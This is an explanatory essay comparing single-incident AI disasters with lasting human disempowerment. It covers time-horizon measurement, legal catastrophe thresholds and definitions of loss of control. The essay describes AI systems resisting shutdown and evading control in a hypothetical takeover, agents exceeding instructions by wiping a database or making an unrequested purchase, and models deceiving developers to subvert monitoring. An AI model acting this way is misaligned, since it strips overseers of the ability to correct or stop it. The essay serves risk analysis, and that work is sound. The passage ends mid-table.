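# Single-incident disasters and lasting human disempowerment: how much AI autonomy each requires

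## Two kinds of AI catastrophe and the question of autonomy

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) worry about at least two very different outcomes, both called "AI catastrophe". One is single-incident damage, meaning very large harm (in deaths, money or lost essential services) that investigators can trace to one event, whether or not society later recovers. The other is lasting disempowerment, in which humanity permanently loses meaningful influence over its future and any realistic way to regain it. Arguments about whether present systems could cause a catastrophe often shift from one meaning to the other.

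A contractor that maintains software for a country's banks, hospitals and power companies puts an AI agent in charge of routine changes. One night the agent misreads an instruction and, in an hour, destroys all the systems in its care, including the backups, before engineers cut off its access. Payments stop, hospitals turn patients away, and people die. Over the next eighteen months the country rebuilds, holds an inquiry and rewrites its laws.

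In another country, ministries, companies and the army spend fifteen years handing their work to a group of AI systems that share an aim nobody intended. The systems do the work well, but they also steer appointments, filter what officials read, and evade each attempt to control them. When parliament votes to switch one of them off, the others prevent the order from being carried out. No single week looks like a disaster. At the end people still hold elections, but no vote, strike or law can change the country's course, and the same has happened in every other country.

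The outage may kill far more people than the slow takeover, but its survivors still decide what happens next. Official documents mostly use a third phrase, "loss of control", which means that people cannot reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Loss of control can be brief or permanent, local or global, so the phrase covers both the outage, where it lasts an hour, and the slow takeover.

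### Agents and autonomy

An AI agent takes actions itself, whereas a chatbot writes an answer and leaves a person to act on it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it do things such as run code or send messages to other agents. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition, and they quote OpenAI's wording, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition is more useful here because it leaves open how much the agent does alone, which is the question in dispute, while OpenAI's includes independence in the definition.

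Autonomy is how far an AI system acts without human direction or approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats it as a design decision separate from capability, since a developer can vary how much the user has to be involved while holding the agent's capability fixed. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can switch the approvals off. This gives the agent more autonomy without making the underlying model more capable. Anthropic found that newer users let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among users who have had about 750 sessions.

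None of this depends on how long the system acts. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) cites American government guidance from 2005 that defines a fully autonomous system as one "expected to accomplish its mission, within a defined scope, without human intervention". The mission might take a second or a decade. The takeover story adds sustained adaptive action, meaning the pursuit of one end over a long period while adjusting to obstacles and to people who resist. The agent in the outage has a great deal of autonomy, since nobody approves its steps, but almost no sustained adaptive action, since it meets no resistance and finishes within the hour. Asking how much autonomy a catastrophe requires therefore raises two questions, and most of the argument concerns the second. The first is how much the AI must be able to do without human approval, and the second is how long it must be able to keep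 pursuing its goal despite obstacles and resistance.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The most common proxy for an AI system's ability to sustain work on a long task comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the method.

They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score automatically. One is to identify which of four files is a shell script (3 seconds for a person). Another is to write a program that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes), and a longer one is to make a tool that tests trading strategies run much faster (8 hours). Skilled professionals were timed on most of the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts,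 which one very slow worker distorts less than an ordinary average.

AI agents tried the same tasks, about eight times each, and the researchers marked every run as a success or a failure. Agents succeed less often at tasks that take people longer. For each agent the team fitted a curve to that decline:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *p* is the agent's predicted chance of success at a task that takes people time *t*. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. The fit determines β and *h*. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time.

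The 80% horizon is the point where the same curve passes through 0.8. With natural logarithms, this happens at *t* = *h* / 4^(1/β), so if β is about 0.86, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% one. Kwa and colleagues found similar gaps, with the 50% horizon between four and six times as long as the 80% one. METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, gives a typical pair of 2 hours 42 minutes at 50% and around half an hour at 80%.

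A model's chance of success on a particular task at its 50% horizon can be far from 50%. GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one long task, because many workers could split them up. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

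The human timings are the weakest part of this evidence. When METR enlarged the collection to 228 tasks, 31 of them were eight hours or longer, but people had been timed on only 5 of those 31. The other lengths are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples also may not mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI systems, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

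The trend is therefore better supported than any single value, and it is steep. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) estimates that the best models of November 2026 can complete tasks that would take a person about a working week.

### Three durations, and a number that is none of them

An AI system's "time horizon" is the amount of serial human labour it can replace with a 50% success rate, according to METR (2026), a note by one of the original paper's main authors. The term can be misread as the length of time the system can keep working, but the system's running time is not part of the calculation. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

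Records of real use show how wide the gap can be. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, was nearly 5 hours. Anthropic measured how long the agent in Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was around 45 seconds, and even the 99.9th percentile was only about 42 minutes. Anthropic points out that the figures are not directly comparable, since users interrupt the agent and it stops to ask questions. Still, the METR estimate does not mean that the agent works unattended for five hours.

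The preparation for a catastrophe, the AI system's actions, and the resulting harm can each last a different length of time. In the outage, companies spend years connecting their systems and handing over access, the agent acts for an hour, and the country suffers for eighteen months. In the takeover, the systems act for fifteen years and the harm never ends. Preparation is hard to separate from action in the takeover because the systems spend much of those years making their own position safer.

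Harm can last for years even if whoever caused it acted only briefly, and a disaster can take years to develop without anyone having followed a long plan.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation group Apollo Research, use the phrase "state of vulnerability" for a condition in which advanced AI systems have, or could acquire, enough access, resources, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be a system pursuing the wrong goals or a simple malfunction. A society might therefore become vulnerable over many years before a disaster that happens within hours.

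How much autonomy the AI system needed depends on who did the preparation. If people gave it access for their own reasons, it needed no sustained effort to get that access. But if the system worked for two years to obtain the access, those two years count as sustained adaptive action, however brief the final act. Stix and colleagues' definition covers both cases, so knowing that there was a "state of vulnerability" is not enough to tell how much the AI had to do.

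### The short-horizon argument

Many people take comfort from the fact that AI agents have been bad at long tasks. Put in its general form, the short-horizon argument runs:

1. To cause a catastrophe, an AI system would have to act over a long period, adapting to obstacles and to people who resist.
2. Present AI systems cannot reliably sustain action of that kind.
3. Therefore present AI systems cannot cause a catastrophe.

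The best-known source for this reasoning is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a global assessment by researchers and policy advisers published in February 2026. It says that loss-of-control scenarios would likely require AI systems to operate autonomously for extended periods and carry out complex, multi-step plans. Agents at the time lacked this capacity: they consistently failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* likewise told newspaper readers that agents cannot yet act autonomously for long enough to make such scenarios real. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also judged current capabilities insufficient for a loss of control, but noted growing evidence of the relevant abilities.

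METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max applies the same reasoning quantitatively. METR projected OpenAI's progress on aggressive assumptions and got a 50% horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It judged that most reasonable projections would stay under 20 hours, and that this was still too short for catastrophe through either AI speeding up AI research more than tenfold or "rogue replication", in which AI systems acquire and defend the resources to run independently of people. METR also relied on the gap between test scores and performance in messier settings.

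All of these sources make narrower claims than the general argument does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes long operation as necessary for loss of control, in scenarios where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. METR confined its conclusion to two threat models, did not assess misuse or weapons, and warned that sabotage by AI systems inside institutions might be another path to a takeover. Readers arrive at the general argument when they take "not yet capable of taking over" to mean "not yet dangerous".

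Something close to that step does occur for destructive acts. TechInformed reported the February assessment's view that fully autonomous cyberattacks remained limited because AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. That view was soon outdated, and by August the *Singapore Consensus* was calling for continuous monitoring of systems such as Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with frontier-level skill at cyber offence, in case they could power fully autonomous attackers.

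The challenge to the short-horizon argument is that its first premise may be true only if "catastrophe" means lasting disempowerment, while its conclusion uses the word for everything terrible, including the one-hour outage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a reason to suspect this. Its section on reliability, which is separate from the one on loss of control, notes that an agent's failure could cause harm directly, with no opportunity for anyone to intervene, and mentions financial services and energy management as settings where this may matter most. The passage does not say that the agent must operate for long to cause such harm.

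The challenge claims that lasting disempowerment needs sustained adaptive action but single-incident damage does not. Either claim could be true without the other. If both are true, the short-horizon argument applies only to disempowerment, and only for as long as AI systems cannot sustain such action. If very large single incidents also need long and adaptive effort, the argument's first premise survives and the challenge fails. If people can permanently lose their influence without any AI system acting at length, a short time horizon offers little reassurance about disempowerment either.

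## What counts as large damage from a single incident

Whether an AI system could do very large damage in one incident depends on the threshold, and published thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten million. An incident that kills sixty people meets the threshold in California law but falls far short of those used by OpenAI in its safety planning and by writers on global catastrophes.

### The thresholds in use

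SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The archive copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) has the full definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that causes property losses above $1 billion. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

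- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Two other states have copied this definition. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, has nearly the same wording, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the definition in Illinois's SB 315 "virtually identical". Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

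The figures look more like a product of bargaining than of a theory of disasters. SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, applied to mass casualties or $500 million in damage, according to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*. An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 deaths, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. New York also started at 100, and both states ended up at 50.

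OpenAI uses two thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with the new laws, repeats California's figures but leaves out serious injuries. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own plan for the gravest risks, sets a much higher threshold. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI was preparing a new version of this plan in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), but was still applying the existing one on 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The April 2025 text appears to be the latest the company has published.

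Researchers who study global catastrophes set much higher thresholds. In the introduction to their collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested that 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage would count as a global catastrophe and that 10,000 deaths or $10 billion would not, leaving the range in between vague. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report from the Global Challenges Foundation and the Global Priorities Project, set the threshold at the deaths of about a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people today.

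| Threshold | People | Money | People, as a multiple of the state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | more than $1 billion in property | 1 |
| OpenAI's own "severe harm" | thousands of deaths or grave injuries | hundreds of billions in economic damage | roughly 40 to 200 |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million deaths | $10 trillion in economic loss | 200,000 |
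| *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* | about 800 million deaths | no figure | 16 million |

Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold is higher than the state laws' by more than five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in lives and four in money. The thresholds also imply different amounts of money per casualty, with $20 million for California's, something like $100 million for OpenAI's, and $1 million for Bostrom and Ćirković's.

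The money columns also measure different things. California counts damage to property, including intangible property, which could cover stolen funds and perhaps destroyed data, but it expressly excludes falls in the value of equity. If an AI trading system set off a crash that took $2 trillion off the value of shares, none of that loss would count towards California's $1 billion. OpenAI's "economic damage" has no such exclusion. So people who agree that an AI system could cause a financial collapse may still disagree about whether it would legally count as a catastrophe.

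### When many harms make one incident

None of the three state laws defines "single incident", and no court appears to have interpreted the phrase. Its meaning determines which harms count together toward the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion.

The one-hour outage is easy to classify as a single incident because everything follows from one misread instruction. A campaign is harder to classify. Suppose an unsupervised agent steals $3 million from each of 500 companies over six weeks, for a total of $1.5 billion. The campaign is well over the threshold if it counts as one incident, but each theft counted separately is less than a hundredth of the threshold.

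Many copies of one model can also fail together. Suppose a faulty update reaches thousands of copies of a model that hospitals use to check drug doses, and 70 patients in 60 hospitals die on the same afternoon. The copies share one flaw, and the statute refers to "a frontier model", which most naturally means the model a developer trained rather than each running copy. This favours counting the deaths as one incident. But the deaths happened in 60 places, under 60 contracts, and staff in each hospital had their own chance to notice the error, which favours counting them separately.

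After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers spent years in court over whether two planes made one "occurrence" or two, with billions of dollars depending on the answer. Press coverage of California's SB 1047 described its damage threshold as covering a single incident or a set of closely linked ones. The state's legislators could have reduced the uncertainty in SB 53 by including similar wording about linked incidents, but they did not. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a rival bill, sets its threshold at the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or $1 billion in property damage. It does not mention a single incident, so harms that built up over several years might qualify.

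For the question of autonomy, it is sensible to treat harms as one incident when they share a cause, such as one instruction, one plan or one flaw. A single incident can therefore last for weeks. The agent that robs 500 companies may have to adapt to new defences every day for six weeks, while no copy of the hospital model acts for more than a few seconds. We therefore cannot tell from the amount of damage how long an AI system had to act to cause it. Anyone who thinks that such damage needs no sustained adaptive action has to show this from cases, because it does not follow from the definition.

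### Losing control without countable damage

SB 53 treats evading the developer's control as a way for a model to cause damage, not as damage in itself. The legislature's findings at the start of the act list loss of control as a source of catastrophic risk, alongside hacking and biological attacks. But the definition that developers have to apply covers only casualties and property losses, so an escape that injures nobody and destroys nothing does not count toward the threshold.

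The word "risk" makes this a little less strict. An escape that did no harm may still be good evidence that the next one could, and a large developer's published framework must cover the risks of models that circumvent oversight during internal use. But the risk the developer has to assess is still the chance of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in lost property.

SB 53 has a separate category, the "critical safety incident", which developers must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. It might have closed the gap. It covers four situations:

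- someone accesses, alters or takes a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without authority, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a loss of control causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

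For a loss of control, this lowers the requirement from more than 50 casualties to a single injury. Property damage alone is not enough. Deception is the only situation on the list that requires no harm, but it must demonstrate a higher risk of a disaster as originally defined, with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses. The list therefore doesn't cover a model that leaves its test environment through a permission somebody forgot to remove, if it deceives and injures no one.

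In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. eWeek reported that the company then paused its largest planned training run of one type and began tightening its safeguards. It also reported that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed cases of models reaching real organisations during evaluations. None of the reported consequences comes close to $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties. Whether California's reporting duty would apply to such a case depends on whether anyone was injured or the model deceived its developer, but people were worried about the episode for other reasons.

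The gap is probably deliberate. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis from the last days before the bill passed, lists the changes legislators made to meet opponents' concerns. One restricted certain kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". There is a reasonable case for this change, since officials can count injuries but the act does not define "loss of control", and without a harm requirement a developer might have to report every agent that ignored an instruction.

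A less obvious gap is that, on a natural reading, SB 53 does not count an accident like the outage as a catastrophic risk, however many people it kills, even though it is one of the plainest examples of single-incident damage. The agent in the outage destroyed systems it had permission to change, and people died, perhaps many more than 50. But it did not help with a weapon, and it did not evade anyone's control before engineers cut off its access. Its conduct was not theft or extortion, and a prosecutor would struggle to call an honest mistake murder. The remaining category is "cyberattack", another term the act does not define, and an accidental deletion fits it poorly. The outage may still be reportable as a loss of control that caused death. The rival Illinois bill handles accidents better because it includes unsupervised conduct that would be a crime of recklessness or negligence if a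 human did it.

The slow takeover fits the statute even less, because it may not include any incident that anyone could date, and because a population's influence over its own future is not property.

### What people can restore afterwards

All of these thresholds measure severity, meaning how many people an incident harms and how badly. The state laws do not measure recoverability, meaning whether the people and institutions that remain can restore what they lost. California's test adds deaths and serious injuries into one total, so 51 serious injuries satisfy it just as 51 deaths do, even if all the injured recover within a year. A $1.2 billion theft that police reverse within a week appears to count the same as a fire that destroys factories worth $1.2 billion.

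Services are usually the easiest thing to restore. After an outage, engineers can rebuild the systems, and many failed payments can go through a few days later. But some losses are permanent. If an agent erases a land registry and its backups, officials can reconstruct part of it from deeds and bank files but may never recover the rest. Reopening a hospital after two days also comes too late for a patient who needed surgery on the first day.

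Financial ruin involves both transfers and destruction of wealth. Stolen money still exists, and a court can order the thief to return it. If the thief has vanished, a government can compensate the victims, which spreads the loss across taxpayers without undoing it. But rebuilding a burnt factory uses labour and materials that would have produced something else. Recovery in the aggregate figures is weak evidence that the victims have recovered, because a national economy may return to its old size within a few years while some of the families who lost a business never own one again.

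Mass casualties are the least reversible of the three kinds of damage, because nothing restores a life and compensation for a death goes to somebody other than the person who died. They are not necessarily the closest to a permanent catastrophe for humanity, though. Even a death in a road accident is irreversible for the person who dies, but it does not close off humanity's future. The Black Death killed something like a third or more of Europe's people in the middle of the fourteenth century, but the survivors still had farms, towns and laws, and over the following centuries the population regained its earlier size and passed it.

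Conversely, the slow takeover can irreversibly damage humanity's prospects without irreversibly injuring any individual. People may all be alive, housed and well fed on the day they lose their last means of changing course.

OpenAI's framework mixes these two meanings of irreversibility. The company tracks capabilities most closely only if their severe harms would be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people would feel the harm at once or that no feasible measure could put it right. An attack that killed thousands of people would meet both criteria. But OpenAI also uses the phrase "potentially irremediable" for a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities, where part of the concern is that people could lose control of the AI system itself. That loss of control may leave everyone who comes later unable to correct a mistake, which is a different kind of irreversibility from the deaths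 of particular people.

The framework's most severe biological scenario involves millions of deaths. Five million deaths would be 100,000 times the state laws' threshold and would leave more than 99.9% of humanity alive. A death toll doesn't measure the condition of the survivors' governments, their food supply or their control over AI systems, which would determine whether they could still direct their own future.

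## What counts as lasting human disempowerment

Lasting disempowerment needs its own definition because official definitions of loss of control vary widely. Some are met when an agent ignores one instruction, while others require that people can regain control only with enormous sacrifice, or not at all.

### Losing control of one system

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary text that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code on the gravest risks, describes loss of control as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition is easy to meet because losing any one of these abilities is enough. It covers a model that people cannot reliably direct but can still shut down.

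Stix and colleagues give two examples from ordinary use. A coding agent wiped an entire production database after its user told it not to change anything. OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option, although OpenAI had trained it to ask before doing anything irreversible. Neither user could reliably direct the agent, so both cases fit the Code's wording.

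The Apollo researchers doubt that the drafters meant to include such cases. The Code lists loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale from business to business. One unwanted purchase would meet neither condition. This reading is sensible, but it adds a requirement about size, not permanence. The European Commission text treats irreversibility, like speed, as a "contributing" characteristic of systemic risks rather than an essential one. A large failure could therefore count as loss of control even if engineers ended it the same day.

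Two other definitions are about as broad. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines loss of control as starting when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. A model that surprises its developer but obeys every shutdown order might therefore qualify. The paper then examines only power-seeking systems, because a system that resists correction is harder to recover from. The definition in a bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 covers any AI system that operates beyond the scope its operators intended.

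Broad definitions suit regulators, who want to hear about small failures before large ones happen. But an event can meet a broad definition without humanity losing anything it couldn't quickly get back.

### Losing control at great cost, or for good

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a much stricter definition, which requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". It expressly distinguishes such a loss of control from present-day cases of AI systems behaving in ways nobody intended, so the wiped database does not count. The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still uses. Stix and colleagues pointed out that the older phrase left it unclear whether a loss of control would count if recovery were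 very difficult but possible, but the 2026 wording includes such cases.

That wording still groups cases where regaining control is extremely costly with cases where it is impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates them. If regaining control is extremely costly, a government needs plans to contain the AI system, remove the threat and rebuild. If it is impossible, no such plan will help, and only what people do beforehand is useful. The paper's most drastic containment measures include shutting down power and production, which would cause catastrophic harm to the population. People who regained control this way would have lived through a disaster, perhaps one far worse than the outage, but they would not be lastingly disempowered.

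The same AI system might permanently disempower an unprepared society but only cripple a prepared one. Gruetzemacher argues that precautions, such as physical controls that let humans shut down energy supplies, can make recovery possible where it would otherwise be impossible, though with extreme losses.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is also narrower because its section on loss of control covers only "active" scenarios, in which AI systems work to undermine human control. According to a footnote, the section excludes "passive" scenarios, in which people come to rely on AI systems for so many decisions that they can no longer oversee them. The *Singapore Consensus* definition covers both.

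The short-horizon argument includes the judgement that loss of control would probably require long autonomous operation. That judgement concerns active scenarios, where an AI system has to defeat people who are trying to stop it. Even if it is correct for those scenarios, it may not apply where people hand over control themselves.

### Apollo's three degrees of loss of control

Stix and colleagues tried to settle the meaning of "loss of control" by examining the concrete scenarios researchers describe. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, and kept passages that either narrated the events leading to an outcome or argued in detail how an AI system could cause it. Each scenario also had to fit at least one of four official definitions. Of the 40 scenarios left, only 12 described the outcome concretely enough for the team to estimate its economic cost.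 The team found published estimates of the same or a very similar event for half of these, and made rough calculations for the other half.

Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction. Of the other eight, two involve failures of critical infrastructure and two involve engineered pandemics. The remaining four are a large war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of human manipulation.

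The team plotted the scenarios by severity and persistence. Persistence means how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing further harm and to interrupt the harmful process it has already started. In their comparison with a row of falling dominoes, interrupting the harm means stopping the row halfway, not standing the fallen ones up again. Persistence is therefore different from recoverability. The outage has low persistence because engineers stop the agent within an hour, even though the country needs eighteen months to rebuild.

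Each scenario's score comes from its estimated cost:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\log_{10}(\text{cost in dollars})}{\log_{10}(5.5 \times 10^{14})}$$

A cost of $1 scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion scores 100. Each tenfold increase in cost adds about 7 points, so the cheapest of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, already scores 71. The team then divided the graph into three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Its upper limit is a score of 62, or about $1.4 billion, which the team took from an American government assessment of national-level threats. None of the 12 scenarios falls here.
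- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Eight scenarios fall here. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems and resists removal while hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, until people take the systems offline.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent. The four extinction scenarios fall here.

The wiped database and the unwanted purchase are deviations, which the team proposes not to call loss of control. The absence of small scenarios from the graph is only weak support for this proposal, because the team selected works about the implications of future AI progress, whose writers have little reason to describe a wiped database.

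More seriously, the team used the same cost estimate for both axes, so each of the 12 scenarios has equal scores for severity and persistence, and they all lie on one diagonal line. The researchers acknowledge this, and think the two are nearly equivalent for the scenarios they plotted. But the graph cannot show a case where severity and persistence differ, such as a very destructive event that people can stop quickly, or a harmless process that nobody can stop. The outage is close to the first case and the slow takeover is close to the second, so the graph cannot help us compare them.

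The researchers also excluded human disempowerment from their study because they considered its nature uncertain, so in practice their "strict" category contains only extinction. Economic cost would have been a poor measure of disempowerment, because if AI systems took over the world's decisions and output doubled, the formula would include no cost for the takeover.

### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control by combining the EU wording about directing, modifying or shutting down a model with the Californian wording about evading control and committing what would be a crime if a human did it. It then sorts models into three tiers by capability.

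| Tier | What the model can do | How well it can evade control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but below the level of expert humans | Deceives only in narrow situations, after heavy prompting |
| 2 | Has about the same impact as an expert human on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades many kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
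| 3 | Outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects and operates alone for extended periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect evasion or rule it out |

OpenAI's examples for the top tier include following detailed plans undetected, and acquiring resources and expanding capacity "against active countermeasures". This is very close to sustained adaptive action. The examples suggest that OpenAI associates the worst loss-of-control risks with AI systems that operate for a long time against opposition, but OpenAI gives no argument in the framework that those risks require it. OpenAI describes the tiers as exploratory, except those for risks from AI systems improving themselves, and says they may change substantially.

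The tiers also measure abilities, not outcomes. A tier 2 model, which can hide software flaws from expert reviewers, might escape human control if its developer were careless, while a tier 3 model might never do so. None of the tiers covers whether people could regain control afterwards.

### Humanity's influence over its future

All of these definitions concern whether people can control an AI system, whereas lasting disempowerment concerns what people can still influence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that important studies of disempowerment do not present their scenarios as loss of control, although they describe something similar.

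In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) assumes that AI systems will acquire a great deal of power and asks whether humans must then lose theirs. Power in this debate usually means whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals, such as money or advanced technology. One party can gain this sort of power without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich, while everyone else becomes healthier and more able to do what they want. But if one party gains power over another and controls them illegitimately, the other is disempowered by definition. Inferring directly that humans will become powerless because AI systems will become powerful confuses these two kinds of power.

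Bales separates three things that humans could lose:

- Under **domination**, AI systems have illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach also has power over the players, but they consent to it and it serves their interests, so the coach does not dominate them.
- Under **incapacitation**, people lose the ability to build good lives, for example because they cannot get food or shelter, or form social ties.
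- Under **disenfranchisement**, humans lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

The slow takeover is mainly a case of disenfranchisement. Bales treats disenfranchisement as a matter of degree and allows that disempowerment may be temporary. Lasting disempowerment covers only disenfranchisement that is near-total and permanent.

Bales argues that whether powerful AI systems would disenfranchise humanity depends largely on how far-reaching their goals are. A system that aims only to give good advice on one share trade within the next minute has no use for control over civilisation. A system that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, might seek all of civilisation's resources and treat even slight human interference as a threat. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will have such far-reaching goals, and regards the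 existing arguments for radical disempowerment as speculative.

To disempower people by ruling them, AI systems would also have to be strong enough to overpower humans but still have something to gain from human labour or to fear from human resistance. Bales calls this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone" and is unsure that it exists. Even in this zone, trade might serve an AI system better than force, since people would fight back and could use other AI systems to help them. An AI system that took the resources people need could disempower them without ever being in this zone.

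### Extinction, collapse and survival without influence

Philosophers usually call permanent losses of this size "existential catastrophes". Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition covers outcomes that wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, as well as outcomes that leave it alive but severely limit its potential for good. Toby Ord's 2020 definition is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which also includes outcomes other than extinction.

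*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides the possibilities into three endpoints. Human extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, so a catastrophe that kills billions does not qualify if anyone survives. In irreversible civilisational collapse, humans may survive but permanently lose the capacity to restore a viable civilisation, even one unlike the present one. A collapse that lasts for centuries may still be reversible. The third endpoint, permanent human disempowerment, is the same as lasting disempowerment, and it could happen to people who stay healthy and prosperous.

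Lasting disempowerment is not necessarily an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's definition refers to the potential of intelligent life from Earth, and AI systems might count as such life. If they disempowered humanity and then built a magnificent civilisation, that potential could be said to have been fulfilled. Someone who cares about humanity's own potential would probably disagree. Lasting disempowerment concerns who makes decisions, so whether it is also an existential catastrophe depends on how much value the future has lost. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that deciding this requires a judgement about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count.

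They also distinguish people's present influence, *H*, measured from 0 to 1, from *Q*, the probability that people keep or regain meaningful influence after some hazardous AI process has begun. A country under a fragile machine dictatorship might have an *H* near 0 and a *Q* of 0.9, while a free country that is steadily giving away its last means of correction might have a high *H* and a low *Q*. The second country is more likely to be permanently disempowered, even though its people are freer now.

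A second piece of their arithmetic bears directly on single incidents. Let *C* be a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused with the help of AI, and let *E* be the event that humanity reaches at least one of the three endpoints. Then

$$P(E) = P(C)\,(1 - Q_{\text{cat}}) + P(E \text{ without } C)$$

where $Q_{\text{cat}}$ is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints if the catastrophe happens. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, that humanity would avoid every endpoint 95% of the time if it did, and that the chance of reaching an endpoint without any such catastrophe is 2%. The first term is 0.5% and the total is 2.5%, so four fifths of the risk would involve no great disaster. Nobody knows the real numbers. But evidence that AI systems can or cannot cause great disasters bears mainly on the first term, and the second could be the larger one.

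### Three hard cases

The definitions give different answers when we apply them to difficult cases.

| Definition | An agent ignores one instruction | A comfortable humanity has no say | People regain control after a century | A few humans rule through AI |
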